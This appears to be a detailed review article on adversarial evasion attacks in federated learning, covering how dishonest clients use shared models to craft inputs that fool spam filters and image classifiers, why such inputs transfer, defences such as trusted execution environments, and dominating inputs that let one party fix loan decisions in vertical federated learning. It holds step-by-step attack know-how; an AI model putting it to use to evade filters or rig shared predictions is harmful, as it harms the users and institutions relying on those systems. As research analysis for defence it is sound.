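Spammers usually have to guess how a mail filter scores a message. If many mail users train the filter together through federated learning, a spammer can join them and receive a copy. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* uses this example to introduce the internal evasion attack, in which a participant in shared training computes adversarial examples on its own model and sends them to other participants. An external attacker, who took no part in the training, has to build a substitute model first.

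Abad, Picek and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning*, class the server as a possible internal attacker too, because it takes part in the training. The server can see every client's parameters, but the experiments on internal evasion use dishonest clients, who know less.

### Why the server sees nothing

Suppose the shared filter blocks every message that scores above 0.50. Under FedAvg, the spammer's attack takes four steps:

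1. The spammer joins with an ordinary mailbox, trains honestly on the mail in it and sends the server normal updates.
2. When training ends, the spammer keeps the final model, as every other client does.
3. The spammer runs an advertisement through this copy, which gives it 0.92. Replacing one word lowers the score to 0.81, and several more replacements bring it down to 0.46.
4. The spammer sends the message to the other clients. Their filters have the same parameters, so they also give it 0.46 and let it through.

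The spammer can test any number of versions in step 3 before sending anything, and a message that passes one filter also passes all the others.

The server sees only the updates from step 1, which the spammer computes just as an honest client would. Defences such as Krum, which rejects updates that lie far from the rest, are designed to detect hostile behaviour during training. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, point out that this kind of attacker shows none. The spammer does the hostile computation in step 3, on their own computer, without sending anything to the server.

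Recipients can still report the spam when it arrives, and later training may use their reports. But they can't tell from the message which client's copy the spammer used. It may also be too late to expel the client, since the attacker that Xiong and colleagues consider can be a former client who left with a copy. That copy becomes less useful only as further training changes the shared model.

All three studies tested attacks in simulated federations, not on a deployed service. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023) describe a scenario they call "conjectured", in which a client copies a model from a device's memory and uses it to design stickers that make other clients' vehicles misread road signs.

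### What a participant knows under each training method

The spammer's attack is so reliable because FedAvg gives everyone the same model. Other training methods give a participant less.

| Training method | What a participant knows of the victim's model | Participant's access | Outsider's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Every parameter | White-box | Black-box |
| Personalized federated learning | The shared part, but not the victim's adjustments | Grey-box | Black-box |
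| Peer-to-peer learning | The parameters that neighbours send | Grey-box, moving towards white-box as the models converge | Black-box |
| Local training | None of the parameters | Black-box | Black-box |

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) note in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that the server in FedAvg broadcasts the model to clients for training, so any malicious client may have white-box access. They conclude that federated learning increases the need for defences against white-box evasion.

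An attacker does not always need to take part in training to get a copy of the model. Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical federation of phones has between a million and ten billion devices, of which between 100,000 and ten million help to train a given model. If the app makes its predictions on the phone, the other devices also receive the finished model, and someone who installs the app after training gets the same copy as a participant. Taking part matters more when a closed group, such as ten hospitals, does not share the model with outsiders.

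**Personalized federated learning.** *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* tests FedEM, a method that assumes each client's data are a mixture of a few underlying distributions. The clients jointly train one component model for each distribution, and the server averages each component across clients. Each client then finds its own weights for combining the components' predictions.

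Suppose three components give a message spam probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. A client with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gets a combined probability of 0.77 and blocks the message. A client with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 gets 0.39 and lets it through. An attacker who tests a message on its own filter therefore cannot be sure how another client's filter will treat it.

However, the attacker has all three components and lacks only the victim's weights. These add up to 1, so only two numbers are unknown. If the attacker finds an input to which all three components give the same wrong label, the combined prediction is also wrong, whatever the weights. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* tested a simpler attack, in which clients with data from different distributions cooperated and averaged their perturbations. Attacks on FedEM succeeded more often as more clients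 cooperated.

Clients can also personalize the final FedAvg model by training it further on their own data. On CIFAR-10, this made internal attacks less successful because the clients' models became less similar, but clean accuracy eventually fell as the models overfitted.

Differences between clients' parameters do not guarantee much protection. Xiong and colleagues assume that FedProx clients can have different models, a setting they call black-box in one place and grey-box in another. With no defence, these clients classified less than 1% of adversarial images correctly, even when their data were non-identical.

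In peer-to-peer learning, what a node knows depends on its position in the network and on how far training has progressed. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) points out that a peer-to-peer node receives each neighbour's individual model, whereas a FedAvg client receives only the average of many clients' models.

Suppose the victim has four neighbours, one of which is the attacker, so the victim's next model is the average of five sets of parameters. The attacker knows two of them, its own and the one the victim has just sent, and may know more if it is connected to the victim's other neighbours. The sets it doesn't know matter less as the nodes converge, because the attacker's own model becomes a copy of the victim's. Many protocols let nodes choose their neighbours, so an attacker could connect directly to its intended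 victim.

Pasquini and colleagues tested privacy attacks, not evasion attacks, but an attacker could use the same messages for both. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) treats each message a node receives as an equation and combines the equations to recover other nodes' private data. An attacker could add any recovered data to a surrogate model's training set.

In local training, every client trains alone, so a participant learns nothing about the victim's parameters. It has only its own model, trained for the same task on different data, which it can use as a surrogate for the victim's.

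### How much the knowledge helps

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* measured these differences on undefended models. It divided each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, CelebA and Fake News, unevenly among 40 clients. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, grouped here into 16 classes that combine four yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling and wearing glasses. Fake News contains news articles that the classifier labels real or fake.

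Every client attacked every other client, using ten steps of PGD and an l2 budget of 4.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget allows a change of about 0.08 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, more than twice the limit in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. A simulated external attacker computed its attacks on a separate FedAvg model trained from a different random start.

| Dataset | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under internal attack | Accuracy under external attack |
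|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Local | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| CelebA | FedAvg | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| CelebA | Local | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| CelebA | FedEM | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Fake News | FedAvg | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Fake News | Local | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Fake News | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

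On CIFAR-10, internal attackers reduced FedAvg's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.00. Locally trained models started at only 0.38 and fell to 0.33. FedEM came between the two. The paper describes this as a trade-off, since sharing information makes the model more accurate but also reveals more about it to the attacker.

On CIFAR-10, giving up the shared model as a defence would lower a client's overall accuracy unless more than 62.5% of its inputs were adversarial. If a fraction q of the inputs is adversarial, the FedAvg model classifies 0.93(1 − q) of all inputs correctly, and the local model classifies 0.38(1 − q) + 0.33q correctly. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but an attacker would choose inputs where a mistake does the most damage.

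The paper acknowledges that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness does not hold on Fake News. Local training beat FedAvg there in both clean accuracy (0.79 versus 0.61) and accuracy under internal attack (0.23 versus 0.00). On CelebA, FedEM also beat FedAvg on both measures, though its lead in clean accuracy was small. A client therefore gives up accuracy for robustness only where the single shared model is more accurate, which may not be the case when clients' data differ greatly.

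The Fake News result needs some caution because FedAvg's clean accuracy was only 0.61, when guessing between two labels would be right about half the time. Accuracy also varied widely between clients, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. PGD changed the list of numbers that BERT, a language model, produced from each article, rather than the article's text. The 0.00 shows how fragile the classifier is, but a forger would still have to find wording that produces the altered numbers.

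A fourth dataset, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, provides little evidence either way. With 50 clients, FedAvg's accuracy was 0.31 on clean inputs and 0.01 under internal attack, compared with 0.29 and 0.04 for local training. The paper reports the trade-off here as well, but the differences are smaller than the variation in clean accuracy between clients.

The advantage an attacker gains from taking part in training depends on the dataset. Against FedAvg, the external attack was almost as damaging as the internal one on CIFAR-10. On CelebA and Fake News, internal attacks reduced accuracy to zero, while the external attack left it at 0.13 and 0.25. These figures probably understate the advantage of taking part, because the simulated outsider had a whole model trained by FedAvg, and a real outsider may not have enough data to train one. Against local models on CelebA, the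 outsider did slightly better than the participants, perhaps because each participant's model had learned from only one client's data.

Two features of the experiments affect the figures for FedEM and local training:

- **Different test data.** The paper measured clean accuracy on the victim's data but built the attacks from the attacker's data. A victim whose own data contain few trucks may mislabel the attacker's truck even without a perturbation, so the fall from 0.76 to 0.13 may include mistakes that the attack did not cause.
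- **A favourable split.** The paper divided CIFAR-10 by first creating three underlying distributions, the same number that FedEM assumed. This probably helped FedEM, although it also had the highest clean accuracy on CelebA, where the division of data was more realistic. When the paper made the clients' CIFAR-10 data more alike, FedEM's clean accuracy and robustness both fell.

### When the app hides the model

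Li and colleagues object that participants in real systems often cannot read the model's parameters. In principle, every client of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has a copy of the model, but the provider can encrypt it or seal it inside the app. A user would then have to break into the app or decrypt its communication with the server, which they consider impractical. These protections would stop many people with an ordinary phone, but a hospital that runs the training software on its own servers may have much easier access to the parameters.

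Avent and colleagues describe two ways to hide a model from clients. The first is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the device cannot read. Many phones lack a suitable one, and existing ones may be too weak for training. The second is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers but requires a lot of computing power. It also protects the model poorly when the phone makes predictions, because the phone needs the decryption key to read the result, and a user who finds the key can decrypt the model.

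Large models do not fit into the protected area of a typical phone processor, which may hold only 30 MB. Queyrut and colleagues therefore built PELTA, which protects just the first layers. PGD works backward from the loss to the pixels, so hiding the layers next to the pixels removes the last part of the calculation. PELTA had to protect only 1.34% of one large image model, using about 15 MB.

On CIFAR-10, PELTA raised this model's robust accuracy from 1.2% to 99.2% under PGD, and from 0% to 90.6% under a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its step size. A smaller network with an older design reached only 57.1% under the stronger attack.

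These results come from a fairly weak attacker, who filled the gap in the calculation with a randomly initialized layer. A stronger attacker would train a substitute for the hidden layers. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge this method but argue that a client would lack the time and computing power. They also assume that the client knows nothing about the hidden parameters, which is doubtful if the federation started from a publicly released model, because the attacker could try the public version's first layers in place of the hidden ones. PELTA offers no protection against black-box attacks, and Queyrut and colleagues leave out side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use.

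An app that hides its model's parameters still has to give its user predictions. Avent and colleagues note that attackers can often reconstruct the parameters from predictions alone. An attacker can also run a query attack on its own device without reconstructing them. If the app works offline and sets no limit on queries, the attacker can make thousands without the provider seeing any of them. Under FedAvg, all clients receive the same model, so an input that fools the attacker's app also fools every other client's.

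The attacker also keeps the data it contributed to training. Li and colleagues showed that a surrogate model trained on such data can produce successful attacks without any access to the app.

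## Why an input built on one node's model fools another's

An adversarial example computed on a surrogate model is more likely to fool the victim when the two models are similar near that input. Researchers measure this similarity by comparing the directions of the models' gradients and the positions of their decision boundaries. In a decentralized system, this similarity depends on how much of their training the two nodes shared.

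### How much the victim's loss rises

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple estimate of the damage. Let g_A be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the input, and g_V the gradient of the victim's loss. With an l2 budget of ε, the attacker would like to step along g_V but knows only g_A, so the change is

δ = ε · g_A / ‖g_A‖.

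Over a short distance the victim's loss is roughly linear, so it rises by the dot product of δ and g_V (multiply matching entries and add up the results). A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors, and δ has length ε. Therefore

rise in the victim's loss ≈ ε · ‖g_V‖ · cos θ.

Suppose a two-class model gives an image's true label a probability of 91%, which is a cross-entropy loss of 0.09. The label flips when the probability falls below 50%, where the loss is 0.69, so the attacker must raise the loss by 0.6. Let the attacker's budget ε be 0.5 and the length of the victim's gradient be 2. An attacker with the victim's parameters can use the victim's exact gradient, so the cosine between the two is 1 and the loss rises by 1.0. If a surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.7 with the victim's, the loss rises by 0.7, which is enough. If the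 cosine is 0.3, the loss rises by only 0.3, and the attack fails unless the attacker can double the budget. If the cosine is negative, the change makes the victim more confident in the correct label.

The cosine between the two gradients is therefore the fraction of the white-box damage that the attacker achieves with a surrogate. The damage itself depends on the size of the victim's gradient but not the surrogate's, so some victims are easier to fool whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

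Under an l∞ budget of ε, the attacker changes each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's gradient. The change raises the victim's loss at pixels where the two models' gradients have the same sign and lowers it where the signs differ. If the victim's gradient for three pixels is 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and the surrogate's has the wrong sign only for the third, the loss rises by ε × (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2) = 0.6ε. A white-box attack would raise it by 1.0ε.

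Demontis and colleagues tested the estimate on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained victims on 5,900 images and surrogates on a different 5,900, using several kinds of classifier. When the cosine was higher, the changes computed on the two models were more alike, and the surrogate attack came closer to the white-box error rate. Simpler, more strongly regularized surrogates transferred better on average, because their loss changed less when the training images changed. They worked about as well with a fifth of the surrogate data. The main findings also held for Android malware, where the attacker could add features to an app but not remove any.

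The cosine is a limited predictor because an attacker needs the victim's gradient to compute it, and some victims have no gradient. Random forests, for example, combine many decision trees, which label an input by comparing its features with thresholds. In one tree that Demontis and colleagues examined, a pixel value above 0.002 was enough to make the label "8". An attack computed on another model raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028 and changed the label.

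*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) raises a more serious difficulty. It found that the gradients of different image-recognition networks were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities close to zero, even though the networks' decision boundaries lined up very well.

A cosine near zero can still matter when an image has many pixels. Two random directions in a photograph with 150,000 inputs typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.05 is about twenty times what chance would give. With a budget of 0.5, a perturbation at that cosine would produce the required rise of 0.6 if the victim's gradient had length 24. The cosine also describes only the starting point, while PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

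### How far apart the decision boundaries lie

The inter-boundary distance avoids some of these problems by measuring where the labels change. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) defines it along a straight line that starts at a correctly labelled input and runs in a chosen direction. It is the absolute difference between the distance at which the first model's label changes and the distance at which the second's does.

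Suppose that moving an input in some direction changes the surrogate's label at a distance of 1.6 and the victim's at 1.9. The gap between the two boundaries, called the inter-boundary distance, is 0.3. A change of length 1.7 in that direction fools only the surrogate, but one of length 2.0 fools both. This is why an attack that makes the largest change allowed transfers better than one that makes the smallest change needed to fool the surrogate.

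Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between the decision boundaries of pairs of models trained on handwritten digits. In the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input, and the boundary of an undefended victim network was a further 0.32 from the surrogate's. Adversarial training of the victim widened that gap to 0.63, for a total of 2.27, which is still less than half of the attack's l2 budget of 5. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction of the nearest digit with a different label, so the similarity between the models extended well beyond a few weak spots.

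The attacker also has many directions to choose from. Suppose the loss is linear and an attack needs only a fifth of the increase in loss that the best direction would give. A theorem by Tramèr and colleagues then implies that up to 1/0.2² = 25 mutually perpendicular directions can be good enough. In their experiments with one pair of networks, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, of which about 25 also fooled the victim. The number of shared directions varies widely with the models, and for a pair of convolutional networks, the standard design for images, the averages were only 15 and 2.

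Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models, even when both models are easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues altered the digit images so that adversarial examples no longer transferred between a linear model and a quadratic one, although both could still be fooled directly. A decentralized system could in principle limit transfer by giving its nodes models that fail on different inputs.

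*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* applied both measures to clients' models on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over pairs of clients.

| Training method | Distance towards another class | Distance in the adversarial direction | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FedEM | 6.82 | 4.48 | 0.78 |
| Local | 24.2 | 24.0 | 1.31 |
| FedAvg with adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
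| FedEM with adversarial training | 8.81 | 32.7 | 0.85 |
| Local with adversarial training | 26.6 | 33.3 | 1.29 |

In the last column, lower values mean closer alignment, unlike with a cosine. The paper gives no unit, but the values may be angles in radians. If they are, the average angles correspond to cosines of 1 for FedAvg, about 0.71 for FedEM and 0.26 for local training. In the example above, where the attacker needs a rise of 0.6, an attack from another FedEM client would then succeed and one from a locally trained client would fail. The measured attacks followed the same order, with the most success against FedAvg and the least against local training.

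Adversarial training hardly changed the alignment of FedEM clients' gradients at the original image, but it increased the distance between them in the adversarial direction from 4.48 to 32.7. The two measures are therefore not interchangeable.

The average distance between clients can also make them look safer than they are. The attack reduced FedEM's accuracy to 0.13, even though the average gap between its clients, 4.48, was almost as large as the attack's l2 budget of 4.5. If every pair had been that far apart, an attacker would have had almost no budget left to reach the surrogate's boundary. But the standard deviation of the gap, 4.81, was larger than the average, so many pairs must have been much closer together.

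### A surrogate trained on the attacker's own data

In these comparisons, the attacker can read its own copy of the model. Li and colleagues studied a weaker attacker, who can't read the model because the app hides it. This attacker is a group of clients who take part in training normally, then pool their data, train a surrogate model from scratch and build adversarial inputs against it.

The experiments divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients, with 500 images each and the same mix of classes. The attack was ten steps of PGD with an l∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.03. The main measure was the transfer rate. Among images that both models label correctly before the attack and the surrogate mislabels after it, this is the share that the victim also mislabels. If there are 800 such images and the victim mislabels 480 of them, the rate is 60%.

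With ResNet-50, an image network, the transfer rate was 2.5% when the surrogate was trained on one client's data, 57.7% with ten clients' data and 83.9% with thirty, but it fell to 68.9% with all 100. Li and colleagues suggest that a surrogate trained on little data fails because it is inaccurate, and that once it has enough data, the main remaining difference is that it was trained in one place while the victim was trained by federated averaging.

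To test this, researchers trained the surrogate in a simulated federation. The transfer rate of its adversarial examples kept rising as they added clients, and reached 99%. The attackers did not need to know how the data was originally divided, because a different random division worked about as well.

Ordinary training techniques helped most when data were scarce. Starting from a model trained on ImageNet and adding altered copies of the images raised the transfer rate from around 3% to 36% with one client's data, and to 48% with two clients'. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack also helped, but the paper is inconsistent about how much, giving a rate above 80% with 3% of clients in one place and 81% with 5% in another.

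Membership helped the attacker because it came with actual training data. Surrogates trained on other images from the same distribution did less well, and training on CIFAR-100 was ineffective. An attacker could obtain labels by querying the victim, but matching one client's data would take 500 queries. That method did slightly better than the basic attack but worse than the surrogate trained in a simulated federation.

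These rates depend on the size of the federation and the data each member holds. In a federation of ten clients, a single dishonest member reached a transfer rate above 60%, and two reached 90%. The even split of the data also favoured the attacker, because it gave each client about 50 images of every class. A phone user may have far fewer images and none of some classes.

An attacker who can read the model during training may do well even with an old copy. Li and colleagues stopped training after about 75 epochs and attacked the final model using copies saved at epochs 20, 40 and 60, with transfer rates of 90%, 91% and 95%. The paper describes the target as a federated model, but the white-box figure given for comparison, 91.48%, is identical to the transfer rate reported elsewhere in the paper between two centralized models, so it is unclear which kind of model this test used. If the result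 holds for federated models, expelling a client shortly before training ends would do little to prevent this attack.

### Whether federated training makes a model harder to fool

Li and colleagues claim that federated models are more robust than centralized models, which are trained in one place on all the data. They support this partly by comparing transfer rates, in percent, between models whose training was stopped at about the same clean accuracy. ImageNet200 is a 200-class selection of ImageNet photographs.

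| Surrogate | Victim | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, small network | ImageNet200, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | Centralized | 91.48 | 68.19 | 83.13 |
| Centralized | Federated | 71.94 | 56.59 | 54.00 |
| Federated | Centralized | 97.67 | 71.84 | 86.74 |
| Federated | Federated | 99.83 | 76.32 | 95.60 |

The federated victim was harder to fool in all three tests when the surrogate was centralized, but easier to fool in all three when the surrogate was federated. The first result therefore reflects a mismatch between surrogate and victim, which an attacker can remove by simulating a federation locally.

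The other evidence comes from white-box attacks. Li and colleagues compared the models after full training and again after stopping both at about the same clean accuracy. For undefended models, that accuracy was 90% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 75% for the small network and 55% on ImageNet200. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Model | Centralized, stopped early | Federated, stopped early | Centralized, full training | Federated, full training |
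|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 1.24 | 3.68 | 0.35 | 3.98 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet200 | 3.68 | 13.42 | 8.41 | 15.68 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 23.27 | 36.44 | 46.09 | 39.11 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 20.89 | 25.50 | 28.92 | 24.35 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet200, adversarial training | 31.20 | 38.31 | 32.84 | 41.13 |

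After early stopping, the undefended federated ResNet-50 classifies five of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, compared with one for the non-federated model, so neither has any useful robustness.

With adversarial training, the gap on CIFAR-10 is large but depends on when training stops. Stopping early cut the centralized ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 46.09% to 23.27%, while the federated model's fell by less than three points. After full training, the centralized model was more accurate on clean images and more robust. Li and colleagues argue that comparing the models at equal clean accuracy is fair, and doing so helps separate robustness from general accuracy. But an operator choosing between the methods would not normally stop training the better model early.

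The ImageNet200 results best support the claim, because the federated model was more robust there at both stopping points. But the experiments don't show that decentralization alone caused the difference. The centralized models used momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, while the federated ones used no momentum and a rate of 0.1, and these settings can also affect robustness.

### Spreading and averaging the data

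Li and colleagues next varied how the federated victim model was trained and attacked it with adversarial examples built on a centrally trained surrogate. They reported Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another.

Dividing the same data among more clients lowered the transfer rate, with correlations of −0.63 for ResNet-50 and −0.83 for the small network. Averaging more clients in each round also lowered it, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.83. The second effect held whether the surrogate had all the data or only 30 clients' data, and when the server used Krum or other alternatives to a plain average.

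The results for non-identical data were less consistent. Allowing each client more classes, which makes the clients more alike, increased transfer for both networks. Li and colleagues also varied the mix of classes with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions, and varied the sizes of the clients' datasets. For ResNet-50, transfer was lower when the class mix or the dataset sizes were more uneven, though the effect of dataset size was only borderline. For the small network, neither had a detectable effect (p-values of 0.76 and 0.84).

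The surrogate was trained centrally in every experiment, so all these changes may have worked by making the victim less like a centrally trained model. The experiments do not show that the same changes would hinder an attacker whose surrogate was trained in a similar federation.

Li and colleagues also offer two theoretical explanations. One is a lower bound on the cosine between the surrogate's and the victim's gradients. The bound gets smaller as clients' data differ more, but this doesn't prove that the cosine does too. The bound also assumes a loss with a single minimum, unlike a neural network's. It cannot hold in general, because it grows without limit as training continues and a cosine cannot exceed 1.

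The second explanation concerns averaging. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained models reduces only one of the two parts of their expected squared error on adversarial examples. The part from mistakes the models share stays the same, and the part from differences between them is divided by the number of models. If these parts are 0.20 and 0.10 for a single model, averaging ten models reduces the error from 0.30 to 0.21. This is correct for averaged predictions, but FedAvg averages parameters, and its clients are not independent because they start each round from the same model. Even where the argument applies, averaging doesn't remove the shared mistakes, which are the ones that help an attack transfer.

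### Distance between clients' data

Xiong and colleagues tried to connect transferability directly to the clients' data. They measured transferability by the gap between the attacker's loss and the victim's on the same adversarial example, so a smaller gap means better transfer. They studied FedProx, whose penalty keeps each client's model near the global one.

The theorem cannot be used as printed. It adds up the signed differences between the two clients' class proportions, which always sum to zero. If the attacker's data are 80% cats and 20% dogs, and the victim's are 30% cats and 70% dogs, the differences are −0.5 and +0.5. The theorem also has a plus sign where the proof has a multiplication. Taken literally, it would give a bound that does not depend on the clients' data.

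The derivation works if D stands for the sum of the absolute differences, which is 1.0 in this example and is also what the experiments measured:

1. If the loss changes by at most ι for each unit of change in the parameters, the loss gap is at most ι · ‖w_A − w_V‖, where w_A and w_V are the two clients' parameters.
2. Both clients start the round from the same global model, so this distance begins at zero.
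3. In each local training step, the distance grows to at most b times its previous value plus η · G · D. Here η is the learning rate, G is the largest gradient, and b = 1 − ημ + ηγ, where μ is the strength of the FedProx penalty and γ limits how fast the gradient can change.
4. After m steps, the loss gap is therefore at most ι · η · G · D · (1 + b + … + bᵐ⁻¹).

With η = 0.01, G = 2, D = 1.0 and b = 1.05, the distance between the parameters is at most 0.02 after one step and 0.041 after two. After 100 steps the bound is about 52, which is too loose to be of much use for a real model. The derivation also assumes that each class looks the same at every client, so it covers clients with different proportions of cats and dogs but not clients whose cats look different.

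More importantly, the result is an upper bound on the gap between the clients' losses. If the other terms are small, clients with similar class proportions must have similar losses. When the proportions differ, the bound allows a large gap but does not require one, so it does not prove that the difference protects the victim. The victim can also misclassify the input even when the gap is large. If the attacker's loss is 6 and the victim's is 4, the gap is 2, but the victim still gives the true label a probability of less than 2%.

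The experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Clients whose class proportions differed more tended to have larger loss gaps, with Spearman correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. Attack success also fell sharply as the distance between the two models' parameters grew.

However, the undefended models' robust accuracy stayed below 1% even with non-identical data. Xiong and colleagues write that attacks tend to be slightly less effective on non-identical data, but their tables list "< 1" in both cases, so readers cannot see a difference. Non-identical data did lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 94.49% to 87.01% for one network and from 88.67% to 75.56% for the other. They do not explain how attack success could fall sharply with distance while robust accuracy in the tables stays near zero. Perhaps the models in the tables were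 still close together, since each had trained for only three passes over its own data since the last common model.

### When non-identical data help

The studies tested different pairs of models, which is why they appear to disagree about whether non-identical data protect a victim. Non-identical data can hinder a transferred attack only if they make the surrogate differ from the victim's final model, and federated training is designed to reduce that difference.

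FedAvg completely removes the differences between clients' models, so non-identical data gave its clients no protection from one another in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*. FedProx limits those differences with a penalty, which may be why Xiong and colleagues found so little protection. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred somewhat less with non-identical data because they attacked the shared model from outside, using a surrogate trained differently.

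FedEM provides the clearest evidence that differences between models protect clients, because its clients keep different models after training and were less robust when their data were more alike. The protection is only partial, since the clients still share their component models. Local training produced the most different models but greatly reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

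## Attacks on predictions that combine features from several parties

In vertical federated learning, the features are split among several parties. No party can make a prediction alone, so a dishonest party can influence every prediction.

Suppose a bank and a retailer want to predict whether a customer will repay a loan. The bank has columns for income and past loans, and the retailer has columns for purchases and returns. Each prediction takes four steps:

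1. The bank and the retailer find the records they hold on the same customer.
2. Each runs its own columns through its own "bottom model", which outputs a list of numbers called an embedding.
3. Each sends its embedding to a coordinator, which joins the two and runs them through a "top model".
4. The coordinator returns the prediction to both parties.

The parties never share their raw columns. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, write that these systems often pay each party according to how much its data contributed to the prediction, which gives a party a financial reason to exaggerate its influence.

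### How one party can fix the outcome

The simplest version is logistic regression. Each party multiplies its columns by weights, adds the results, and sends the coordinator that one number. The coordinator adds the two numbers to get s, computes the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and approves the loan if that probability is above 0.5, which happens when s is above zero.

Suppose the bank's number ranges from −3 to +3 across customers, and the retailer's normally ranges from −2 to +2. The table shows the decision for three customers.

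| Retailer sends | Bank sends −3 | Bank sends −1.5 | Bank sends +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Refuse (0.03) | Refuse (0.12) | Approve (0.92) |
| +1.6 | Refuse (0.20) | Approve (0.52) | Approve (0.99) |
| +8 | Approve (0.99) | Approve (1.00) | Approve (1.00) |

The retailer can flip the decision for the second customer by raising its number from −0.5 to +1.6, which has the same effect as an ordinary adversarial example. If it sends +8 instead, the result is an approval whatever number the bank sends.

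The coordinator could reject numbers outside the retailer's normal range. A retailer that always sent +2 would still get an approval whenever the bank's number was above −2, which might be the case for most customers. Many of these customers would have been approved anyway, so a high approval rate alone does not measure the attack's effect.

### Adversarial dominating inputs

Pang and colleagues use the term "adversarial dominating input" for an input that produces such a contribution. Formally, the attacker's input is dominating if the variance of the joint output stays below a small limit as the other parties' inputs vary. In their experiments, they paired the attacker's input with the other party's test inputs and measured how often the joint model gave the attacker's target label. They classed the input as dominating if this happened for at least 95% of the pairs, or 99% in a stricter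 test.

They also proved that such inputs exist when the attacker can send anything. The table above shows why this holds for logistic regression. Their proof for neural networks covers a top model with one layer that replaces negative totals with zero. The attacker pushes the total so far below zero that the output is always zero. This shows that a party can suppress a score, but not that it can force any label. When inputs must look realistic, a dominating input exists only if the permitted range is wide enough.

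To find a dominating input, the attacker starts with one of its normal inputs and a small sample of the other party's inputs, 20 in most of the experiments. For each sampled input, it computes a change to its own input that pushes the output toward the target label and makes the output less sensitive to the other party. It adds these changes to its input until the input dominates. A small sample is enough because the changes point in similar directions. On MNIST, inputs made with changes rebuilt from five main directions still dominated more than 80% of the other party's inputs.

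A white-box attacker can compute these changes from the gradients of the other party's model. A black-box attacker has to estimate them by comparing the joint outputs for slightly different inputs from the other party. The retailer cannot edit the bank's records, so Pang and colleagues assume that it conspires with a few customers, who give the bank prepared data and tell the retailer what they submitted. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the bank might notice if it investigated its customers' data closely.

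The table shows the share of the attacker's test inputs that could be made to dominate at the 95% threshold. "Limited" means the changes had to stay within each feature's normal variance. The first column of percentages shows the share of inputs that already dominated without changes.

| Dataset | Attacker's features | Other party's features | Unaltered | Limited, white-box | Limited, black-box | Unlimited, black-box |
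|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | Image features | Text features | 0.00% | 42.8% | 40.0% | 45.2% |
| Credit | 13 columns | 10 columns | 25.0% | 87.6% | 54.1% | 99.0% |
| Vehicle | 9 columns | 9 columns | 0.86% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| MNIST | Left half of digit | Right half | 0.87% | 34.5% | 33.9% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Features of left half | Features of right half | 2.63% | 98.9% | 91.3% | 97.7% |

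In a sixth test, the attacker held images and the other party asked questions about them, usually three to ten per image. To succeed on an image, the attacker had to force the same answer to all of its questions. The limited black-box attack succeeded on 10.9% of images.

Access to the other party's model made little difference on most datasets, but knowledge of that party's data mattered more. When the black-box attacker knew only the range of the other party's values, the success rate fell from 33.9% to 15.5% on MNIST and from 91.3% to 69.3% on CIFAR-10. The attack failed when the attacker had no information about the other party's data.

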